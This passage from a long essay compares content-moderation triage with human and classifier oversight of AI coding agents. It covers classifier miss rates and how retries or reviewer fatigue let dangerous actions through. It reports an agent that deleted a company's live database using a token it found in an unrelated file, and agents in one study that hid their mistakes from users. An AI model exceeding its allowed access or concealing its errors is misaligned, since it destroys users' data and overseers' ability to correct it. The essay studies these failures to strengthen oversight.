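The second pass has the same one-sided effect as cross-check. It reviews only the calls that the first pass flagged, so it can release those calls but can't catch any that the first pass missed. These figures imply that it releases about 95 percent of the false alarms and about 11 percent of the real overreaching actions that reach it. That distinction is useful, but on 52 cases the second pass raises the number of misses from three or four to about nine.

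In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. When a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Later tests produced miss rates of 7 and 11 percent, but they used simulated attacks and planted commands, so they don't show whether the earlier 17 percent rate has improved. Anthropic judged auto mode to be much better than running with no checks and arguably worse than having a person review every action carefully.

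Since then, Anthropic has added rules that the user's consent cannot override. For instance, the classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. For actions covered by these rules, the classifier no longer has to determine whether a vague request permitted them.

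### What happens after a refusal

Because a refusal goes back to the agent rather than to a person, the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a mistaken block. The refusal includes an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface.

These limits depend on the low false positive rate. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4 percent of harmless calls, a session would reach twenty after about 5,000 such calls. With the fast filter alone, at 8.5 percent, it would reach twenty after about 235, and long tasks would keep stopping unnecessarily. Real false alarms probably come in clusters, since an agent that is wrongly blocked may try something similar next. Even so, three blocks in a row usually deserve a person's attention, because either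 the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't do or the classifier is wrong about what the task requires.

Letting the agent try again after a refusal gives a dangerous action more chances to get past the classifier. Suppose an agent makes three attempts at the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 17 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 percent. This is pessimistic, because the agent often changes course after a refusal, and a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably recognise the next. But the published miss rate is for single actions, and the user cares about whether the dangerous result happens at all. Making the classifier stricter after each refusal would help, so that a second attempt at something similar needed clearer permission from the user.

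### Cursor's figures

Cursor, a competing coding tool, uses a similar design. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats have at least one interruption. Some business customers had previously seen about 40 percent of actions blocked. As in auto mode, a blocked agent gets an explanation and can try something safer.

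Cursor's 4 percent is the share of all actions reaching its classifier that it blocks, rightly or wrongly, while Anthropic's 0.4 percent is the share of harmless calls that its classifier blocks by mistake. The tenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that Cursor's classifier makes ten times as many mistakes. Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate. A classifier that let every dangerous action through could also interrupt few chats, so their figures show that the tool has become less annoying but not how safe it is.

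The two classifiers also have access to different information. Cursor's can open files in the project before it decides, which helps when a command runs a script, because the script's contents don't appear in the command. Anthropic's doesn't receive the results of the agent's tool calls, mainly because an attacker may have planted text in them. As a result, it sometimes lacks a fact it needs. If the user never mentioned a job number, for example, it can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

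Cursor's team tested its classifier on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, plus invented cases of rarer dangers. The team also ran the same example through the classifier repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, the team usually found that the written policy was unclear. Content moderation has long had a similar problem with consistency, but between different reviewers rather than between repeated decisions by the same one.

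### How many people the queue needs

The value of the second pass is clearest when people have to review every block. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 actions a day to a classifier with Anthropic's March error rates, and 1 in 1,000 of those actions is dangerous. Suppose also that one person can review 200 blocks a day. That is fewer than the 300 or so posts a day that the moderator in Phoenix reviewed, because a command usually takes longer to understand than a post.

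| | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 93 of 100 | about 8,490 | 43 |
| Both passes | 83 of 100 | about 400 | 2 or 3 |

The fast filter catches ten more dangerous actions but requires about 8,100 more reviews, or roughly 800 for each extra catch. That would be far too many for most office work. For a system that controls a hospital's records or a power station, 40 more salaries might be worth paying, provided that the reviewers recognised a dangerous action among the 90 or so harmless ones that came with it. In a later test by Anthropic, most people approved a dangerous command.

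These staffing numbers are also minimums. Three people can handle 600 blocks a day and would receive about 483, so they would be busy 80 percent of the time. Two people would fall further behind every day. The 43 people in the first row can handle 8,600 blocks a day and would receive about 8,583, so they would be busy 99.8 percent of the time and delays would be very long. To give prompt answers, a company would have to hire several more.

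Some companies built their own queue like this. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer sent each of an agent's pending actions to a small model that approved about 90 percent and passed sensitive ones to a person through the messaging service Slack. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that the engineer dropped the project when auto mode appeared. If the other 10 percent of 100,000 actions had all gone to people, Nuro would have needed 50 reviewers by the same arithmetic.

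### Idle agents and finished ones

Triage carries over well from platforms to agents. Most actions are harmless and quick checks can clear them, leaving the rest for slower checks and human reviewers. It also makes sense in both settings to treat severe actions differently from minor ones. Triage becomes difficult when an agent's action has to wait for review.

A post can sit in a review queue without holding up its author, but an agent waiting for approval may be unable to continue. An hour's delay is tolerable for a spam report but can halt an agent's whole task. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The engineer at Nuro once started an agent at 10 p.m., and it finished at 5 a.m. with three proposed code changes. If it had needed his approval at 10:05, it might have done nothing all night. An agent could lose less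 time by working on something that doesn't depend on the blocked step, but in many tasks the next step depends on the result of the last one.

The alternative is to let the action run and review it afterwards, as platforms do with most posts. This is sensible for an edit that the user can easily reverse. But Meta can rank posts by how fast they are spreading because much of the harm has yet to happen when a reviewer sees them. A command that deletes a database does its harm in a few seconds, so a reviewer would see it too late even if the queue were perfectly ordered. Under Meta's default for celebrities, the deletion would go ahead while several people reviewed it. Waiting for review is the safer default for actions that are hard to reverse, but an operator who chooses it has to either leave agents idle or pay for spare reviewers.

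A platform escalates a hard case to someone with more knowledge or authority than the first reviewer, whereas auto mode sends it back to the user. That is often right, because many of the classifier's misses depended on what the user had meant, which the user knows best. Some users also choose in advance to review certain actions themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. But the user who said "cancel my job" may not know whose job the agent is about to cancel. That question should go to the job's owner, who didn't start the agent and may not be at work to answer it.

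## Reviewer fatigue and inattention

In review work, "fatigue" can mean either psychological injury from looking at violent or abusive material, or inattention, when a reviewer who has checked hundreds of routine cases stops noticing the rare harmful one. Content moderators face both, but people who approve an agent's tool calls mostly face inattention.

### Injury from disturbing material

Sarah Roberts, an American scholar of information work, began interviewing moderators when few users knew that the job existed. In *Behind the Screen* (2019), she describes people who could not stop thinking after a shift about what they had seen, and who often avoided discussing it with family and friends. Newton's report from the Phoenix office, published the same year, describes a new moderator who had to watch a video of a murder during training and tell the class whether it broke Facebook's rules.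 She left the room and cried until she had trouble breathing. Staff had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from such material, and some still had symptoms of trauma after they left the job.

These accounts show that the work injures some people, but they don't show how many. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research and had to draw partly on other jobs with similar exposure, such as police work. It discusses counselling, limits on exposure, and software that blurs images or removes their colour.

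Little of this applies to people who supervise coding agents, because a command to delete a folder isn't disturbing to read, but it applies fully to people who check agents that handle abusive material. Those agents include the language models that now do much of Meta's moderation. The models could greatly reduce reviewers' exposure. But if they handle the easy cases and send the difficult ones to people, the remaining reviewers may see fewer posts and find a larger share of them upsetting.

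### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a task that imitated a radar sweep, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second and sometimes jumped two. Volunteers watched for the double jumps, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 movements. Detection fell by about a tenth in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

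Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent this decline in vigilance. According to Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect, which is a bad sign for any product that relies on a reminder to review carefully.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. Many analyse it with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to report a difference. The ability is

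d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For permission prompts, a hit means rejecting a dangerous command, and a false alarm means rejecting a harmless one. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways a reviewer could go from catching 80 percent of dangerous commands to catching 60 percent.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | d′ |
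|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later, more reluctant to reject anything | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Later, worse at telling them apart | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Later, reading only three prompts in four | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 |

The reviewer in the last row judges as well as ever when reading, but approves a quarter of the prompts unread. From the totals alone, this looks like a mixture of reluctance and poorer judgment. Klein and Feltmate think this possibility weakens the older evidence that people become worse at telling signals apart. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) also blame lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time, and tracked when their minds wandered. A clearer display won't help someone who isn't looking at it, so the remedy depends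 on why reviewers miss things.

Mackworth's signals disappeared within a second, whereas a permission prompt stays on the screen until the user answers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where an image stays visible until the radiologist moves on. Answering permission prompts is therefore more like screening than like Mackworth's task, and screeners have a related problem with rare targets.

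Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people sometimes become so used to answering "nothing here" that they answer before they have finished looking. A developer who has approved an AI agent's actions 40 times in a row is in much the same position.

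Experts make the same mistake. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared how specialists read mammograms in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where it was common. The specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent of the same cancers in the other session, so harder images in the clinic can't explain the difference.

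The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An AI agent's dangerous commands come in many kinds, including deleting a database, publishing a password and stopping a colleague's job. Even if a user sees one dangerous command a month, years may pass between two of the same kind.

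Inattention to rare events is often sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and careful reading takes ten seconds, a user spends almost three hours reading for every dangerous prompt. A developer with a recent backup could easily spend less time repairing the damage. Inattention is a bad habit for someone working on a hospital's live records, but the prompts may look the same in both cases.

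### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment that measured this habit directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew the experiment only as a coding study, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier.

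The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic did not report whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, which would affect how much of the decline can be attributed to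 tiredness.

Tiredness also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many had presumably stopped reading prompts long before the study, or had never read them.

The setting may have made the testers look worse than ordinary users. They had no work of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a deletion in a test environment didn't matter. They also lacked a developer's knowledge of a familiar project, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. But people often take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, and a subtler mistake would presumably have been harder to spot than these clearly dangerous commands.

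The comparison also favoured the classifier because the planted command had nothing to do with the testers' task. In earlier tests, the classifier's most troublesome misses came from vague requests such as "clean up the PR", where the danger depended on what the user meant. Real users know what they meant, but that knowledge gave the testers no advantage in spotting an unrelated command. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether users or the classifier would be better at catching a plausible misunderstanding.

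Anthropic has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These were not random samples, and users who chose auto mode may have had different projects. The auto mode percentage would also be lower if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in that mode. But the difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, and it held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

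The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for a careful developer on a valuable project. To match the classifier on commands like these, though, such a developer would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to block them. Owning the project seems unlikely to make that much difference, at least for someone answering dozens of prompts a day.

### Reviewing plans instead of prompts

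According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent shows them before it starts work, but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. This difference alone doesn't prove that people think hard about plans and click through everything else.

But a plan covers many actions. If a task produces 16 prompts and the user has an independent 3 percent chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39 percent. Users may object to about as many tasks whether they review plans or individual commands. They may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, while most individual commands contain nothing to object to. Neither rejection rate measures how many dangerous actions people catch.

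Plans still have a practical advantage because the user makes one decision before work starts, instead of 16 while trying to do something else. That decision also suits the user, who knows what the task is for but may not know what a particular command does.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of supervision in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Forty-eight people supervised agents on live websites under four arrangements, which differed in how much the participants delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based arrangements. But participants with a plan were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it became visible. Whether they stepped in depended partly on whether they recognised that a decision was needed. Planning seems to reduce mistakes more than it improves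 people's ability to catch the rest. It could even make the remaining mistakes harder to catch by making them rarer.

A plan also leaves out most of what the agent will do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who planned with agents, set limits in advance, watched the work and checked the results. Some treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. But an approved plan to "remove unused branches" doesn't specify whether the agent will remove them from the user's machine or from a shared server.

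### What experienced users do

People who use agents a lot are more likely to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

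Anthropic suggests that experienced users, instead of approving every step, now watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns alone. Most turns probably need no intervention, though, and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds.

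Part of the increase in interruptions should follow automatically from users switching off approvals, because they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a command and have to interrupt it instead. If users interrupted 1 percent of turns in manually approved sessions and 21 percent in the others, raising the share of sessions without approvals from 20 to 40 percent would increase the overall rate from 5 to 9 percent, assuming sessions of equal length. This would happen even if nobody watched more closely. Such a large gap between the two kinds of session seems unlikely, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

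The most experienced group is also unusual. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more confident from the start, in which case experience didn't cause all of the difference.

We learn more from the reasons people gave for stopping the agent than from how often they stopped it. Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons.

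Experienced users therefore seem to be supervising the quality of the work, perhaps better than beginners who approve each command. The study gives much less evidence that they are protecting themselves against serious accidents. A user can notice from a few minutes of activity that an agent has misunderstood a design, but a destructive command may finish before the user has read it. Experienced users probably lose little protection by giving up individual approvals, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught. Giving them up is neglectful mainly if users have no other safeguard, such as a classifier or a backup.

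People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks. Among the agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic considers these estimates upper limits. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

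### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

People can lose concentration within a single session, and over years of supervising agents they may also lose skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." A good overseer has to understand the task, follow what the agent is doing and judge it critically. People maintain those abilities by doing the work themselves, but they use agents to avoid doing it. As the agent improves, they also have fewer occasions to intervene. When a serious failure happens, it is likely to be unusual and to require the skills they have stopped practising.

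The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim, and the developer counts the approval as evidence that the plan was good, future models learn to produce plans that tired people approve. This can happen without any developer intending it.

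The argument combines claims with very different amounts of support. It is well established that people approve agents' actions without much scrutiny, but less certain that using agents gradually destroys the skill to supervise them. For the second claim, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, early measurements of brain activity in people who write essays with language models, and developers' own accounts of feeling distant from their code. To test it properly, researchers would have to follow the same people over months and measure how well they find an agent's mistakes without help. The feedback loop is plausible but still a hypothesis.

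One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a result to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. The February study gives the objection some support, since experienced users had changed how they supervised, but it didn't measure whether they had become better or worse at finding mistakes.

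Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools would solve only part of the problem. People can trust a clear explanation too much, and no interface can by itself eliminate the fatigue of long sessions or make up for a user who isn't equipped to oversee the system. Some companies may expect better-trained models to make supervision unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that such training depends on human judgments, which are unreliable if the people giving them are tired or deferential. This argument is weaker for training that uses other signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, although tests miss problems too.

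*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, names four conditions a person needs to supervise an agent at all. The table applies them to the agent that tried to delete old branches from a shared server.

| Condition | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | To understand that the agent may act on shared branches as well as the user's own |
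| Observation | To see which branches the command would delete |
| Control | To be able to forbid changes to the shared server |
| Intervention | To be able to stop the command before it runs |

A permission prompt lets a reviewer intervene but usually provides little else. Passi and Singh found that companies concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation button is easier to build than a useful account of what an agent has done. A reviewer asked to approve an action on a list of branches can read the prompt with full attention and still make the wrong choice if they don't know whose branches they are.

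Giving reviewers more information doesn't always help. In one example, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two American presidential birthplaces are farthest apart. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read the messages and considerably longer to check them.

Passi and Singh also observed a biology lab that was testing agents on fruit fly data. The lab's researchers wanted an agent to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only by reviewing the method. They knew how to do the analysis themselves, which is the kind of skill that Mitchell and colleagues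 worry people will lose.

Passi is an author of all three of these works on overseeing agents, so they are better read as one developing argument than as independent confirmation.

### Remedies for inattention

Asking people for fewer decisions gives them less to read and makes dangerous actions a larger share of what they see. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 1,000 was dangerous, the classifier's two checks blocked 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. If people review only the blocked actions, about 17 percent of what they see is dangerous, instead of 0.1 percent. If they search commands the way they search bags, they should then miss a smaller proportion of the dangerous ones they review. But they never see the 17 dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

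Sending more cases to a human reviewer can reduce safety, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a reviewer who gets tired. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by making an agent send many harmless requests before the harmful one. Limiting how many prompts each person receives would help, provided that the agent stops at the limit instead of continuing unsupervised.

Planting test cases is another way to make reviewers encounter danger more often. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, made students better at finding the Ts in the original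 displays. False alarms stayed rare, unlike in some earlier experiments. A single block of practice displays midway through the task worked about as well.

In further experiments, students searched for both a T and an O, and the planted cases helped most with whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students directed their eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted letter, without inspecting more of the display. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common as well as from the feedback.

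An operator could easily plant fake dangerous commands in the same way, since Anthropic has shown how to display a dangerous command without running it. But planted deletions might teach people to look for deletions and do little to help them notice an agent sending code to the wrong place. Becker and colleagues added displays that raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 percent. When real danger is very rare, reaching 25 percent would take about one fake danger for every three genuine prompts, which few developers would tolerate. With far fewer fakes, an employer could still see which reviewers have stopped reading, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance of staff.

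Mackworth's work supports breaks and rotation, which suit a team whose whole job is review. For moderators, rotation can also limit exposure to disturbing material. It is less suited to overseeing coding agents. A developer can't easily hand over prompts to a colleague who doesn't know the project, and even the testers who had seen few prompts blocked only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating between work with and without an agent to preserve skill, which could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve attention in a particular session.

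The evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding a second person reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, using planted cases worked no better than using a second reader. If two people each caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and erred independently, together they would catch about 25 percent. Matching the classifier would take about 15 such people.

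In Anthropic's experiment, adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have barely improved on the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Apparently the commands that the classifier missed tended to be hard for people too.

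A second reviewer is more useful when they know something the first one doesn't. The owner of a shared server can tell that a branch is still in use, even if the classifier and the agent's user would both allow its deletion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if the reviewer sees a few important changes, understands the system and has time to read them, but much less sense if they have already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

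## Stopping and undoing harm

Recognising a dangerous action helps only if someone can stop it or undo its effects. Platforms do this mainly by removing posts and penalising users after they break a rule. Operators of AI agents rely more on limits they set in advance, many of which work even if nobody recognises the danger.

### Penalties and limits

A platform can respond to a harmful post most simply by removing it. It can also leave the post up but reduce its reach, for example by keeping it out of recommendations. It can penalize the account with strikes, temporary restrictions or bans.

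Strikes can both deter users and teach them the rules. Bickert (2023) reported in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes don't break the rules again within 60 days. Facebook therefore replaced most early blocks, which could last 30 days, with warnings and explanations. The figure doesn't prove that warnings work, since many of these users might have behaved well anyway. But many offenders do seem not to know the rules. In a survey described in Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 44 percent of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 36 percent said Meta had misunderstood their post.

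Some violations are too serious for a warning. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company can disable an account after a single post containing child sexual exploitation.

The operator of an agent has different tools. Narrow permissions limit the agent to the systems its task requires. An isolated workspace, or sandbox, keeps the agent's mistakes away from live data. The operator can also delay risky actions, cap spending, pause the agent, or roll back what it has done. These limits reduce the need for review. At Cursor, allow-lists and sandboxes already cover many commands, so the classifier checks only a small share of what agents do.

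A limit can also stop an action that the agent should have questioned. In one test described in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model tried to transfer $5 million because the transfer appeared in its instructions. The transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money. A spending limit would have stopped it even if the account had held enough.

Most of a platform's tools have a rough equivalent for agents.

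| On a platform | For an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | Roll back a change | A rollback can erase other people's later work |
| Reduce a post's reach | Run the agent in a sandbox | A sandbox limits harm before anyone finds a violation |
| Give a strike | Correct the instructions or retrain the model | A strike can also deter |
| Suspend a feature | Withdraw a tool or permission | Very little |
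| Ban an account | Revoke the agent's passwords and keys | The same model keeps running elsewhere |

Suspending a feature is the closest match. In May 2019 Facebook began barring users from live video for a set period, such as 30 days, after one serious violation, as Youn reported in *After New Zealand mosque attacks, Facebook changes its livestream policy* (2019). A suspended user can't broadcast an attack from that account, even if the penalty hasn't changed their intentions.

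### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was working in a test version of the software when it hit a problem with a password or key. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, but the volume held live data. Rental firms lost bookings, and some couldn't find records for customers who had arrived to collect their cars.

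The agent made the deletion with an API token, a digital key for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version of events. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover a single project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately and also made its backups look unavailable.

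Railway recovered the data and now holds deletions for 48 hours on both routes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the project's settings had contained explicit safety rules, which evidently did not stop the agent. A token restricted to the test version would have made the deletion impossible, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. Neither control requires software or a person to judge whether the deletion makes sense.

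### The case against borrowing from moderation

Some trust and safety professionals, including Jeff Dunn, chief risk officer at the dating app Hinge, doubt that their usual methods suit agents. The abstract for a talk he is due to give in March 2027, listed in an IQPC conference programme, describes moderation as a loop in which someone posts, someone reviews the post, and someone gets banned. Dunn expects the loop to stop working because "AI agents don't post, they act." They open accounts, buy things and send messages for people who may never log in to the platform. That leaves "nothing to review and often no one to ban," so Dunn wants to act before harm occurs, by governing what agents are allowed to do.

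The command that deleted PocketOS's database was a single, readable item that a person or classifier could have checked, so "nothing to review" is an overstatement. But a dating app normally wouldn't have the agent's log or instructions, only a new account and some messages. Dunn's objection therefore applies better to sites that other people's agents visit than to operators who run their own agents.

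A fuller version of the case includes five claims. An agent's actions may be irreversible, and may happen too fast for review. Harm can come from a series of steps that each look harmless. The same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user authorised. Finally, a ban doesn't deter software.

### Actions that nobody can take back

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer with no effect outside the conversation, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have altered a database. An early irreversible step also limits how anyone can correct later ones.

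Many of the tools that agents use can do lasting harm. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 tools only read. The operator can restore the earlier state exactly after using an R1 tool, while R2 allows a small remaining difference that the operator has accepted. R4, the most severe class, includes tools that send content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. About 62 percent of the tools were in R0, and 115 of the other 203 were in R4.

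These numbers describe the available tools, not how often agents use them, and the classes are debatable. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. He put most of the others in a more severe class. Part of the disagreement was over whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. Like content moderators, people who classify agents' actions need facts that the item doesn't contain.

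An operator can undo an agent's change exactly only if someone saved the earlier state, the operator has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, a rollback can do harm. If an agent damages a file at nine, a colleague adds a paragraph at ten, and the operator restores the undamaged copy at eleven, the colleague's paragraph is lost. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with files and databases. Merging the versions preserved later work in a separate paragraph, but someone still had to choose between overlapping edits.

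A backup may also cover one kind of deletion and not another. In a help-forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted data in a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were "two very different scenarios." Railway kept a snapshot for restoring whole volumes that had been deleted, but this customer's volume still existed and only its contents were gone.

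There is also little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Some of those only correct the agent's own memory. Reversing an outside effect, such as a payment, was rarer still. Operators can probably undo more than this suggests, because databases and cloud services have their own recovery tools, but operators can't assume that an agent comes with one.

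Making actions reversible may also make agents less careful. In tests reported in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), researchers replaced an irreversible action with a reversible one for 13 agents. Under one condition, four agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often. That can be sensible when mistakes are easy to undo. But under another condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who doesn't know about a mistake won't undo it before the recovery period ends.

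Posts can do irreversible harm too. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. By then at least one viewer had saved a copy. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen) reports more than 800 visually distinct versions, some made by people filming their screens.

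*Christchurch terrorist attack and Christchurch Call*, a university working paper, concludes that governments could not eliminate material like the Christchurch video from the internet without draconian censorship. PocketOS got its database back, but nobody could recover every copy of the video. Whether a harm can be undone depends more on whether information has spread, or whether someone has kept a copy of what was lost, than on whether an agent or a person caused the harm.

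### Faster than a person can react

How fast an agent works affects how much it can damage before anyone intervenes. If harm builds up at a steady rate,

loss before a stop = rate × harm per action × time to detection

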